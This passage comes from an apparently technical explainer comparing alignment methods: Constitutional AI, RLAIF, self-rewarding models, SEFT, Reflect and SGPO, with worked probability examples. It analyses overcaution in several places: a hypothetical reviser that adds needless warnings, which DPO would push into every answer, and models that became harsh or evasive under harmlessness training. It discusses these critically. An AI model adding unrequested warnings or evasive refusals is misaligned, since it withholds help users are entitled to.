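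The bottom row depends only on the reviser. Each round starts from the latest answer, so with more rounds the result depends less on the original draft and more on the reviser's habits, which determine where the answers eventually settle. This reviser leads to good answers, but one that added a needless warning in 10% of cases and never removed one would eventually put a warning in every answer.

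For the same reason, Snell and colleagues expect that a student usually can't outperform its teacher. A student that matches its teacher exactly copies its errors along with its correct answers. The small addition model slightly outperformed its teacher, but that doesn't refute the argument. If a teacher is usually right and its errors are scattered, the correct answer is the most likely one in the target distribution. A student that always gives its most likely answer can then avoid many of the teacher's errors, though not those the teacher makes consistently.

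In practice, training only approximates $q$, because each prompt comes with at most a few sampled revisions and the student has to estimate the rest of $q$ from patterns across prompts. In return, the trained model takes much less compute to use, since it writes one text per prompt, while four rounds of critique and revision require nine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for reasoning models, in which a compute-intensive process explores and checks solutions and a distilled model then runs quickly.

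### Why a revision can be better than the draft

A model can improve on its own answer without new information from outside because it can read the whole draft when it revises. While drafting, it commits to each token before it has produced the next. When revising, it can compare the beginning with the end and change an early sentence because of a later one. It also uses more computation on the problem.

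This only helps if the model is better at recognising faults than at avoiding them. Bai and colleagues tested a related ability before they built their method. On 221 pairs from earlier work, models picked the more helpful, honest or harmless answer well over 90% of the time. They then wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle forms of harm. On the combined set, large models did significantly better when they reasoned step by step before choosing. Choosing between two answers is easier than finding the fault in one, so these results are only indirect evidence that models can criticise their own drafts.

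The model also receives different instructions when it revises. The helpful RLHF model drafted harmful answers largely because its training had rewarded it for helping, and the revision request gives it a different goal. Dromedary and the original context distillation rely on added context alone, while critique and revision also lets the model inspect a draft. Bai and colleagues did not compare revised answers with answers drafted under the same principles, so their results don't show how much the added context and the inspection of a draft each contribute.

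The Mercury example suggests that inspection helps most when an error can simply be removed. The critique identified all three errors, but the revision only deleted them or made them vaguer, without supplying the year 1859 or the fourth power. A model can delete a doubtful claim even if it can't produce the correct one. Removing harmful content is mostly deletion, which may be one reason the method worked early for harmlessness.

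Dilkes and colleagues describe self-feedback in general as limited by what the model can already do. Their experiments with added instructions met a similar limit. They appended one of five problem-solving strategies to some copies of each mathematics problem, used reinforcement learning on the answers, and at the same time trained the model to reproduce the correct answers without the strategy. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved by 5.0% over the same reinforcement learning without strategies. A 4-billion-parameter model did not improve, and before training, the strategies had not widened the range of problems it could solve in 256 attempts.

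## Where does human judgement enter when nobody labels comparisons?

A model that revises its own answers still needs a standard for judging improvement, and much of that standard comes from people. They write the principles and many of the prompts, and their labels often trained the model that does the revising or judging. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, call fine-tuning with a prompted model as judge "annotation-free". The term usually means only that nobody labelled new answers for that training run.

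### What people supplied to the revision methods

Bai and colleagues claim more narrowly that Constitutional AI uses no human labels for harmfulness. People still contributed a great deal. Crowdworkers wrote all the helpfulness prompts and 42,496 of the red-team prompts. The researchers wrote the demonstrations, the revision principles and 16 more principles for comparing answers. The helpful RLHF model that revised the answers had learned from human comparisons, which partly explains its skill at following a revision request.

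Human judgement also entered after training had begun. When some models trained in the later reinforcement-learning stage became too harsh, Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory answers. They made that decision by reading the models' output, so a count of labels would not include it.

Dromedary, which started without any RLHF, comes closer to fitting the phrase. Sun and colleagues call their method "virtually annotation-free" because people wrote fewer than 300 lines for it. These lines consist of the principles, worked examples and 195 seed prompts. An earlier project supplied 175 of the prompts, and the other 20 describe types of question that a model is likely to get wrong, such as those that need legal expertise or real-time information.

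Sun and colleagues compare this with 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT. That figure matches the total number of prompts in InstructGPT's three stages, so it seems to include the third stage's prompts, which nobody labelled, and to count a whole ranking of answers as one annotation. Dromedary needed far less human work however it is counted, but a line of principle is hardly comparable to a line of comparison data, because one principle can affect many thousands of answers.

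The same paper applies a stricter test to the assistants Alpaca and Vicuna, which learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. Sun and colleagues say that such models indirectly inherit the human supervision used to train their teachers. By that test, Constitutional AI also inherits human supervision, as does self-evolution fine-tuning (SEFT), in which developers first train the reviser on ranked answers.

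A model can even write the principles. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, gave models a small set of prompts labelled harmful or benign. Each model wrote a safety guideline, tested it on further prompts and revised it based on its mistakes. The researchers then used SFT and DPO to train the model to behave as if it had the guideline. A rule-based filter kept refusals to harmful prompts and answers to benign ones.

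People here decide which requests are harmful and leave the wording of the rule to the model. Whether that works depends on the model. Wang and colleagues put guidelines in the prompt and scored how well models refused harmful requests and answered benign ones. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 96.0% with its own guideline and 89.6% with a prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies. A 4-billion-parameter model did better with the human-written policy, scoring 86.0% compared with 77.6% for its own guideline.

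### Comparisons made by a model

DPO and reinforcement learning can also work without human comparisons. In an early example, the second stage of Constitutional AI, SL-CAI generated two answers to each red-team prompt. A separate pretrained model then received a multiple-choice question with the two answers as options and a randomly chosen principle for comparing them. Its probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" became the label. Bai and colleagues fitted a reward model to 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied over 40% of the comparisons.

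In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) replaced all the human labels with AI labels, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and compared the results directly with RLHF. They took pairs of answers from existing datasets of human preferences and gave each pair to a large Google model, PaLM 2 L. For summaries, the model wrote a rationale, and the researchers then recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token. Because models tend to favour an answer based on its position, the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

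Human evaluators preferred RLAIF summaries to those of an SFT model 71% of the time, and RLHF summaries 73% of the time. When they compared RLAIF and RLHF summaries directly, they preferred each equally often. In conversations designed to provoke harmful answers, they rated 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, against 76% of RLHF's. Both methods used the same datasets of paired answers, so differences in the results should mostly reflect whether humans or an AI model judged the pairs.

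Lee and colleagues also tried a direct version without a separate reward model, in which the judging model scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model that training started from. Evaluators preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 66% of the time.

Human labels still influenced RLAIF indirectly, through the choice of prompt for the labelling model. The researchers tried many prompts and kept the one whose labels best matched human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. Someone starting on a new task without human comparisons could not choose a prompt this way.

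Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used DPO instead. Their model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each new prompt. It then scored each answer out of five under a written rubric, three times, and the software averaged the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a DPO pair, unless their scores were equal. After DPO on 3,964 such pairs, the model wrote and scored the answers for a second round of 6,942 pairs. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% before the first round to 20.4% after the second.

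Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 3,200 highly ranked human-written examples and 1,630 examples of judging. A model had written the judgements, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. Another model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the new prompts, and the researchers used Anthropic's Claude 2 to help decide when to stop training.

Self-Alignment Optimization goes further, because the prompts, answers and rankings all come from the model being trained. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave the model a short description of a person and had it write a question that this person might ask. The model then wrote two answers and chose the better one. The researchers trained it with SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model.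 Training with 60,000 prompts raised the win rate of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it from 38.1% to 66.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with model judges.

The researchers still wrote the judging criteria, and Google and Meta had already put the starting models through instruction tuning and RLHF. The personas came from a public collection generated from web text. Without them, 45.7% of the prompts were repeats, and the win rate in a smaller experiment fell from 72.3% to 62.5%.

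Yin and colleagues also varied the judge. Training on Gemma's own rankings gave a win rate of 74.0%, compared with 52.8% for GPT-4o's rankings and 8.8% for random ones. The surprising lead over GPT-4o should be read with some caution, because the measure seems to favour long answers. Training on rankings that always preferred the shorter answer gave only 3.3%. After a correction for length, rankings by the small GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than Gemma's own.

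The source of judgement and the training loss are thus separate choices:

| Source of judgement | SFT | DPO-style loss | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | InstructGPT's first stage | Original DPO | InstructGPT's third stage |
| A model | SL-CAI, Dromedary | Self-Rewarding, Self-Alignment Optimization | RLAIF, RL-CAI for harmlessness |

The rows show only the immediate source; the models in the second row had often learned from people earlier. According to Lambert, developers now also use models to score answers against rubrics, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program cannot check.

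Changing the loss can't make up for missing judgement. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability the model already gives it. If training fits this reward perfectly, one round squares every answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to one. In the earlier three-answer example, B would rise from 50% to 66%, while A, the best answer, would fall from 20% to 11%. The example's average reward would drop slightly, from 0.45 to 0.43. This kind of training helps when the model's most likely answer is also its best.

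### What a label costs

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a human comparison of two summaries cost $0.67 and one by GPT-4 cost $0.06. The gap has since widened. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues put a human comparison at about $1.30, based on an earlier project's payments to crowdworkers. A synthetic one cost them $0.010 for helpfulness and $0.019 for summaries, including writing the conversation and both answers. More than 98% of the helpfulness cost went on judging, because the judge model voted 32 times on each pair, at about $0.0003 per vote.

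Simpler labels cost less, whether they come from people or models. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling one TikTok comment for hate speech cost $0.083 with human annotators and $0.001 with GPT-5.2.

Banerjee and colleagues then used SFT followed by DPO to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the data each budget could buy. Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, and it never caught up on summaries.

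These results are useful for deciding how to spend a budget, but they are weaker evidence about human judgement than they appear. The synthetic and human datasets differ in their answers as well as their labels, and the human-labelled summaries date from 2020, when models wrote worse summaries. In addition, a model judged the final outputs. The human data also varied in quality. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit scores made every model worse, while a dataset from annotators with explicit guidelines kept improving results as the budget grew.

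### How often people and models agree

Agreement depends heavily on what is being judged. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) measured it for the persuasiveness of arguments, and Banerjee and colleagues measured it for summaries and helpfulness. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) measured it for whether an assistant's answer breaks a stated rule.

| Judgement | Two people agree | Model agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
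| More persuasive argument | 56% | 72%, with the majority |
| Better summary | 60% | 66% and 78%, with two individuals |
| More helpful answer | 80% | 72% and 76%, with two individuals |
| Answer breaks a stated rule | 89% | 87% |

The summary and helpfulness rows are based on only 50 pairs each, which two of the researchers labelled. Matching a majority is also easier than matching an individual, because some individual mistakes cancel out. Still, it makes sense that people agree most when they apply a specific rule.

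Many disagreements are about whether a difference matters. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie while the other picked a winner. Close comparisons are also harder. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 when one model was clearly weaker and 0.43 when the two were close. A model judge matched the majority 81.3% of the time. As models improve and their answers become harder to tell apart, labels from both people and models will probably get noisier.

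Lee and colleagues report that their labelling model matched human preferences on summaries 78% of the time, while people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. The comparison favours the model because they measured its accuracy only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident, and they chose its prompt for how well it matched those labels. On helpful dialogue, the best prompt reached 69%.

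One way to improve a model judge is to show it a good answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models as judges against human labels. With the researchers' own prompts, average accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.1% when the judge could see an answer by GPT-4o. They then used answers by another strong model, DeepSeek-V3, to guide smaller models that judged their own outputs for DPO. They say this method needs no external human or AI feedback, which is true only if a stronger model's answers don't count as feedback.

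Agreement rates also don't distinguish random mistakes from consistent ones. In the three-answer example, A should beat B in 62% of comparisons. If labellers reverse 15% of their verdicts at random, A still wins 58%, and a large enough dataset will show that it is better. But if a judge favours long answers and adds 0.6 to B's score because B is longer, A wins only about 48%, and more labels from that judge increase confidence in the wrong order. People have consistent biases too, but a model judge applies the same bias to every pair.

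Adding more model judges may not help. In *TaP* (2025), models agreed with each other on more than 90% of comparisons, while people agreed on nearly 80%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in model answers, one 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences predicted human verdicts better than a majority vote of eight model judges. High agreement between models can therefore reflect shared habits.

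### Human labels and written principles

The main reason to keep some human labels is that they provide a check from outside the model. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that model judges sometimes respond to superficial features, such as the year of a citation, and differ from people in how they penalise inconsistent citations. A model trained on its own verdicts may be unable to detect such errors.

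Comparisons can also capture values that no one has written down. Cai and colleagues point out that a reward model can represent goals that are very hard to describe. Someone may know which of two letters of condolence is kinder without being able to state the rule. Lee and colleagues regard trained human experts as the gold standard for high-stakes fields such as medicine and law. Bai and colleagues worry that developers who need less human feedback may release systems that people have hardly observed.

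Written principles are easier to inspect than comparison labels. Bai and colleagues argue that nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and summarise them. In their earlier work, for example, crowdworkers asked to choose the more harmless answer often chose evasive ones. When the researchers later wanted a model that explains its refusals, the old comparisons were still biased towards evasive answers, and correcting that would have required new human labels. With a written principle, they could change a sentence and have a model relabel the data.

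A principle's effect depends on how the model interprets it, though, and a short list leaves much open to interpretation. Bai and colleagues think a wider group of people should eventually develop the principles.

Developers can combine human and model labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), model labellers followed nearly the same written guideline as the human annotators and were given up to eight already labelled examples. Simply pooling the labels has been less successful. Lee and colleagues found no gain from adding AI labels to human ones, and in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, mixed data nearly always did worse than the better source alone. Neither study tested a division of work that seems more sensible, in which people write the principles, a model applies them at scale, and people label a small set of new examples to find where the model has misapplied them.

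## Does fine-tuning on revised answers match DPO?

Fine-tuning on revised answers has matched DPO on some benchmarks, but mostly when a stronger model wrote or revised the answers. A fair comparison of the two losses would use the same model, its own drafts and revisions, and equally careful tuning for each loss. The main comparisons all depart from this design, often by enough to explain their results.

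### SEFT's adaptive reviser

*Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) makes one of the most direct comparisons. Its method, SEFT, trains a reviser and then uses SFT on the revised answers to align another model, the policy.

Chen and colleagues trained the reviser on Nectar, a dataset of 183,000 prompts, each with seven answers ranked by GPT-4. They used 30% of the data to train a preliminary reviser by SFT to turn a prompt and one of the six lower-ranked answers into the top-ranked answer. This reviser greatly improved poor answers but tended to make good ones worse. As measured by one reward model, a 7-billion-parameter version raised the scores of the lowest-ranked answers by 3.36 points on average and lowered those of the top-ranked answers by 0.33.

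The researchers therefore used the other 70% of the data to teach the reviser to decide how much to change. Before it writes an answer, the adaptive reviser writes one of three labels: major revision, minor revision or no revision. To create labels for training, the preliminary reviser rewrote each draft, and a reward model scored both versions. The label depended on the gain in score:

- **Above 1.0:** major revision, with the top-ranked answer as the target.
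- **Between 0.3 and 1.0:** usually minor revision, with the same target. In a random 20% of cases, the label was no revision and the target was the unchanged draft.
- **Below 0.3:** usually no revision, with the unchanged draft as the target. In a random 20% of cases, the label was minor revision.

The random exceptions allow for the reviser getting better as its training continues.

Each label is based on how well the preliminary reviser handled a draft, so a draft that needs revision can still be labeled "no revision". In one published example, a user asks for Greek myths about evil parents with a good child. The reward model scored the draft 4.25 and its revision 2.19, so the label was "no revision". Yet the draft describes King Cadmus as Semele's husband and killer, and calls the goddess Hera a stepfather. In the myth, Cadmus is Semele's father, and she dies when Zeus appears to her in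 his full glory. Training on this example teaches the reviser to leave these errors uncorrected.

Even so, the labels worked as intended on average. The adaptive 7-billion-parameter reviser raised the scores of the top-ranked answers by 0.10 instead of lowering them, and still raised those of the lowest-ranked answers by 3.28. Chen and colleagues chose a 32-billion-parameter version for training the policy. It labelled 83% of the top-ranked answers as needing no revision and 87% of the lowest-ranked as needing a major one, and hardly ever used the label for a minor revision.

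### SEFT against DPO

Policy training has two phases, both using the same roughly 61,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. In "internal evolution", the policy drafts the answers, the reviser improves them where it can, and SFT trains the policy on the results. In "external evolution", the drafts come from Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, a larger model from which Chen and colleagues also built the reviser. The reviser revises these drafts, and the policy goes through SFT again.

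The researchers tested the policies on two benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's on 805 instructions, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn conversations, scored from 1 to 10.

| Starting model | Further training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
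| Zephyr-7B | None | 6.4% | 6.33 |
| Zephyr-7B | SFT on the dataset's chosen answers | 8.7% | 6.99 |
| Zephyr-7B | DPO | 13.2% | 7.34 |
| Zephyr-7B | SEFT | 15.6% | 7.32 |
| Zephyr-7B | SEFT, 60,000 more prompts | 16.6% | 7.47 |
| Phi-2 with SFT | None | 6.8% | 6.62 |
| Phi-2 with SFT | DPO | 9.6% | 6.78 |
| Phi-2 with SFT | SEFT | 9.7% | 6.93 |
| Phi-2 with SFT | SEFT, 60,000 more prompts | 12.6% | 6.87 |

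For Zephyr-7B, SEFT beat DPO by 2.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and tied with it on MT-Bench. If each of the 805 comparisons were a simple win or loss, each model's score would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the lead is only weak evidence that SEFT is better. The DPO score also comes from a public leaderboard, for a model that other developers trained. Chen and colleagues ran DPO themselves only on the smaller Phi-2, where the two methods tied on AlpacaEval 2.0.

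SEFT's clearest practical advantage is that it can use extra unlabeled prompts, which raised Phi-2's win rate to 12.6%. DPO could use them too if a model compared the answers, but the experiments didn't include that.

The two methods also drew on different sources of judgement. SEFT's policy never saw UltraFeedback's comparisons, but its reviser had learned from GPT-4's rankings of a larger dataset and was more than four times the policy's size. When Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on each kind of answer separately, most of the benefit seemed to come from the larger model:

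| Answers used for SFT | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| The dataset's chosen answers | 6.99 |
| The 32B model's answers, unrevised | 7.06 |
| The 32B model's answers, revised | 7.11 |
| The policy's own answers, revised | 6.89 |
| The policy's own revised answers, then the 32B model's | 7.32 |

Training on revised versions of the policy's own answers did slightly worse than plain SFT on the chosen answers, and adding 60,000 prompts lowered its score to 6.83. The 32B reviser had rewritten these answers, so even they were not self-revised.

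Training on the policy's own answers before the larger model's did seem to help. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a gradual increase in difficulty. But the combined method also trains twice as long as either phase alone, which could explain the gain, and the table doesn't include a run with two phases on the 32B model's answers. The reviser added only 0.05 points to the 32B model's answers, which is hard to distinguish from noise on 80 conversations.

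### Reflect and its threshold for revision

*Reflect* comes closer to self-revision, because a single model drafts, scores and revises. The model first answers with the whole constitution in its prompt. It then scores its own answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any score is below 3, the model critiques and revises the answer to address the low-scoring principles. Otherwise, the draft is the final answer.

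For example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect a family. The draft lists kinds of shops and recommends checking local laws. The model gives the draft 4 for staying within its role as an AI and 4 for concision, but only 2 for considering different cultural perspectives. Because of the 2, the model revises the draft to add that some communities see gun ownership as a tradition while others want stricter rules.

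Like SEFT's no-revision label, the threshold protects good drafts from needless changes, though the self-evaluation tends to flag violations that a stronger judge model does not. With GPT-4.1-mini and a constitution of 12 principles, revision raised the average score only from 4.55 to 4.65, but it cut the rate of violations (scores of 1 or 2 from the judge) from 7.7% to 3.5%.

The researchers then used the procedure's output to fine-tune GPT-4.1-mini, either with SFT on 1,664 final answers or with DPO on 1,364 pairs of drafts and revisions. The prompts came from real chatbot conversations. The test prompts contained no principles, and the larger GPT-4.1 scored the answers. The original model averaged 1.68, the DPO model 1.70 and the SFT model 4.60.

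At first sight, this is an overwhelming win for SFT. But DPO hardly changed the model's score at all, and the settings give one likely reason:

| Setting | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 3 | 2 |
| Batch size | 3 | 4 |
| Approximate number of updates | 1,664 | 682 |
| Learning-rate multiplier | 2 | 0.1 |

SFT made more than twice as many updates as DPO, at 20 times the learning rate if both multipliers apply to the same base rate. DPO often needs a lower rate than SFT, but this one may have been too low for so little data. The prompts also differed, since half of the SFT examples included the constitution. That probably didn't inflate the SFT score, because the test prompts left the constitution out.

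The DPO pairs may have been an even bigger problem. The rejected answers seem to have been drafts that the model wrote with the principles in its prompt. In the earlier test, such drafts scored almost as well as the revisions, while the model's ordinary answers scored 1.68. SFT therefore trained on examples of the full improvement over ordinary answers, while the DPO pairs showed only the small improvement from draft to revision.

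The DPO loss also cancels any text that the two answers share at the start. Suppose both begin with the same passage $c$, after which the preferred answer continues with $a$ and the rejected one with $b$. The gradient then contains only the difference between the continuations:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(ca\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(cb\mid x) = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,c) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(b\mid x,c)$$

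For example, one published revision of an answer about online harassment repeats several paragraphs of the draft almost word for word, including a poetic comparison of the internet to a garden, and adds a joke about a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives. SFT on this revision would teach the model both the poetic language and the joke. DPO on the draft and revision would teach it the joke but very little about the poetic language, because that appears in both versions.

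The content of the constitution also makes the result less impressive. The researchers deliberately chose principles that the models had not learned to follow, such as adding a poetic framing, gentle humour, a historical parallel from outside the West and a discussion of consequences for seven generations. A score of 1.68 therefore describes a normal answer, not a harmful one. Most of the principles require features that can appear in almost every answer, so SFT could probably teach them from a small dataset. A principle that matters only in rare and difficult cases would be a harder test.

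The researchers worry that the conformity may be superficial. When they put the fine-tuned models through the whole procedure, quality was sometimes lower than an ordinary model's. They suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned to copy the structure of good answers and mention principles by name, so poor answers passed the self-evaluation and were not revised. They also think their judge probably favours answers that list each principle explicitly. If so, the SFT model's score of 4.60 for following the principles is too high.

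### Learning from a stronger teacher

SFT has a better-supported win over DPO when its targets come from a much stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether such a model is more useful as a teacher, which writes answers, or as a critic, which compares them. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and trained several open base models in three ways:

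- **SFT with a weak teacher:** the model learns from GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- **AI feedback:** the model learns from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. It then goes through DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 as the critic.
- **SFT with a strong teacher:** the model learns from GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

On the original AlpacaEval benchmark, AI feedback beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat AI feedback for every base model, and the same happened with Claude in place of GPT-4. When the strong model was both teacher and critic, DPO added little or nothing to SFT on its answers. With Mistral 7B, PPO gained at most 3.4 points over the starting SFT model, compared with about 20 for SFT on GPT-4's answers, though the researchers had limited computing power for PPO.

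Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but only one for DPO, which favoured SFT. But they used the same model with the same instructions to label the training pairs and judge the benchmark, which should have helped DPO and makes SFT's result more surprising.

Their main explanation is that the answers in the pairs limit how much feedback can improve the model. They illustrate this with 100 possible answers, ordered by reward. A weak student mostly produces answers around the 40th percentile, and a strong teacher around the 80th. Feedback on pairs of the student's answers improves the student, but those pairs contain hardly any answers as good as the teacher's. Imitating the teacher brings the student directly to the teacher's level, even though the teacher isn't optimal.

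The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the student gives an excellent answer a probability of 1 in 10,000, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other answer. At a KL weight of $\beta = 0.5$, optimisation multiplies the answer's odds by $e^2$, which raises its probability to only about 7 in 10,000. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability would rise to 69%, but this increase would require an accurate reward for a kind of answer that was probably absent from the reward model's training data.

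This can't be the whole explanation, because in the real experiments one answer in each pair came from the teacher. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the pairs already contained strong answers, yet DPO still added little. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some base models may be less able to learn from comparisons. In one test, they swapped the preference data of two models and found that the choice of base model mattered far more than whose answers were in the pairs. Llama 7B scored 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral 7B's, while Mistral scored 71.1% with its own data and 68.5% with Llama's.

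Answers from a stronger teacher such as GPT-4 contain facts, arguments and structure that a small model may not be able to produce. In self-revision, a model has only its existing knowledge and whatever the instructions add, as the Mercury example showed.

The study does suggest that SFT on self-revised answers should do well when the revisions are much better than anything the model is likely to write on its own. The model could then learn these answers directly through SFT, while feedback on ordinary drafts would have few good answers to reinforce. But once the model's drafts are nearly as good as its revisions, it can learn little more from imitating the revisions.

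### The draft as the rejected answer

SFT on revised answers discards the drafts, so it only indirectly makes their mistakes less likely. DPO directly makes those mistakes less likely if developers use each draft as the rejected answer and its revision as the preferred one. Nobody needs to compare the two answers, because the developers assume that every revision is an improvement.

The earlier three-answer example shows how strong this signal can be. A and B start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. The reviser replaces B with A on 30% of prompts and A with B on 2%, so A wins 15 comparisons for each one it loses to B. The DPO loss is lowest when

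$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(B\mid x)} = \frac{0.2}{0.5}\cdot 15^{1/\beta}$$

The reviser never changes A or B to C, so C loses all its comparisons and its probability tends to zero. Ideal training on one round of revisions would give these results:

| Training | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the revisions | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| DPO on the pairs, $\beta = 1$ | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
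| DPO on the pairs, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

SFT trains the model to give each answer as often as the reviser does. DPO learns which way the reviser tends to change answers and can go further in that direction. In this example, DPO with $\beta = 1$ reaches the same probabilities as very many rounds of revision would, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it moves the probabilities even further. Developers often use lower values still. *Reflect* used 0.1, and Sharma and colleagues used 0.05. Real training usually stops before the probabilities become that extreme.

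DPO strengthens bad habits in the same way. The reviser mentioned earlier adds a needless warning to 10% of answers and never removes one. SFT on its revisions teaches the model to add the warning about 10% of the time. In the DPO pairs, however, whenever only one answer contains the warning, that answer is the preferred one. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the model adds the warning more often, however high the rate gets.

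*SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) trains models on draft-and-revision pairs of this kind. A single model both answers and revises, so its revisions stay close to what it can already write. It first learns to revise from GPT-4 Turbo's rewrites of its drafts. GPT-4 Turbo receives the draft, labelled as low quality, and a reference answer, labelled as high quality. It edits the draft as little as possible, and the result is meant to be no better than the reference. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, rated these rewrites above the drafts 87% of the time and above the reference answers about half the time.

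The researchers removed rewrites whose probability under the original model was unusually high or low. They also added some of GPT-4 Turbo's own answers for variety. They then used SFT to train the model to revise a draft without seeing the reference, which it could otherwise have copied.

In the second stage, the model drafts answers to new prompts and revises them, this time with access to a reference answer while revising. DPO uses the revision as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one. Lee, Jo and colleagues report that, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, this improved on standard DPO by up to 16.0% in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17.3% in win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, the gains were up to 6.3% and 13.9%.

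Compared with standard DPO, SGPO also adds SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's rewrites and gives the model reference answers to work from, so these gains don't measure the value of the rejected draft alone. Comparing DPO on the pairs with SFT on the same revisions would isolate the draft's contribution.

Lee, Jo and colleagues keep the edits small because they think DPO is less effective when the two answers differ greatly. In *Reflect*, small differences are a likely reason DPO failed, but the drafts in the two methods come from different prompts. In SGPO, the model drafts from the user's prompt alone, so the pair contrasts its normal behaviour with something better. In *Reflect*, the principles had already shaped the draft, so the pairs didn't present the model's normal behaviour as something to avoid.

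### Pairs from successive edits

If a model revises an answer several times, each version can form a pair with the next. This produces more training data from every prompt, but the pairs become less reliable with each round. In the three-answer example, about 3% of changes make the answer worse in the first round, 18% in the second, and 35% in the third. After very many rounds, half of the changes make the answer worse. By then most answers are good, so the reviser has few left to improve but still makes a tenth of the best ones worse.

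In the grocery-theft example from Constitutional AI, a pair made from the third and fourth revisions would train the model to prefer an answer that doesn't mention that theft is illegal.

Pairing the first draft with the latest revision avoids most of these errors. In the three-answer example, only about 4% of such pairs are in the wrong order after two or three rounds. Another option is to have a judge model compare the two versions and discard pairs in which the revision is worse. But this requires a separate judgement about which answer is better, which draft-and-revision pairs were meant to avoid.

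### Putting the rejected answer in the prompt

A model can also learn how to revise from rejected answers. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called SRPO. Neither SFT on revisions nor ordinary DPO uses rejected answers this way. However, SRPO relies on human-labelled comparisons, so it is not an example of learning from self-revised data.

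One model learns two tasks: to answer a prompt with $\pi$, and to revise an answer $y$ that it finds in its prompt with $\pi_\dagger$. Let $p(y'\succ y\mid x)$ be the probability that people prefer the revision $y'$ to $y$. The objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi_\dagger}\; \mathbb{E}\big[p(y'\succ y\mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\dagger\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

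The revising side is trained to improve answers as much as possible, while the answering side is trained to leave as little as possible to improve. Both are penalized for moving away from the reference model.

As with DPO, some algebra turns this into a loss on fixed pairs. The best reviser multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(p(y'\succ y\mid x)/\beta)$ and rescales them. Choi and colleagues compare the chance of writing $y'$ with the chance of repeating $y$ unchanged, which has a preference probability of one half. The rescaling term cancels and leaves

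$$p(y'\succ y\mid x) = \tfrac12 + \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\dagger(y'\mid y,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid y,x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\dagger(y\mid y,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid y,x)}\right]$$

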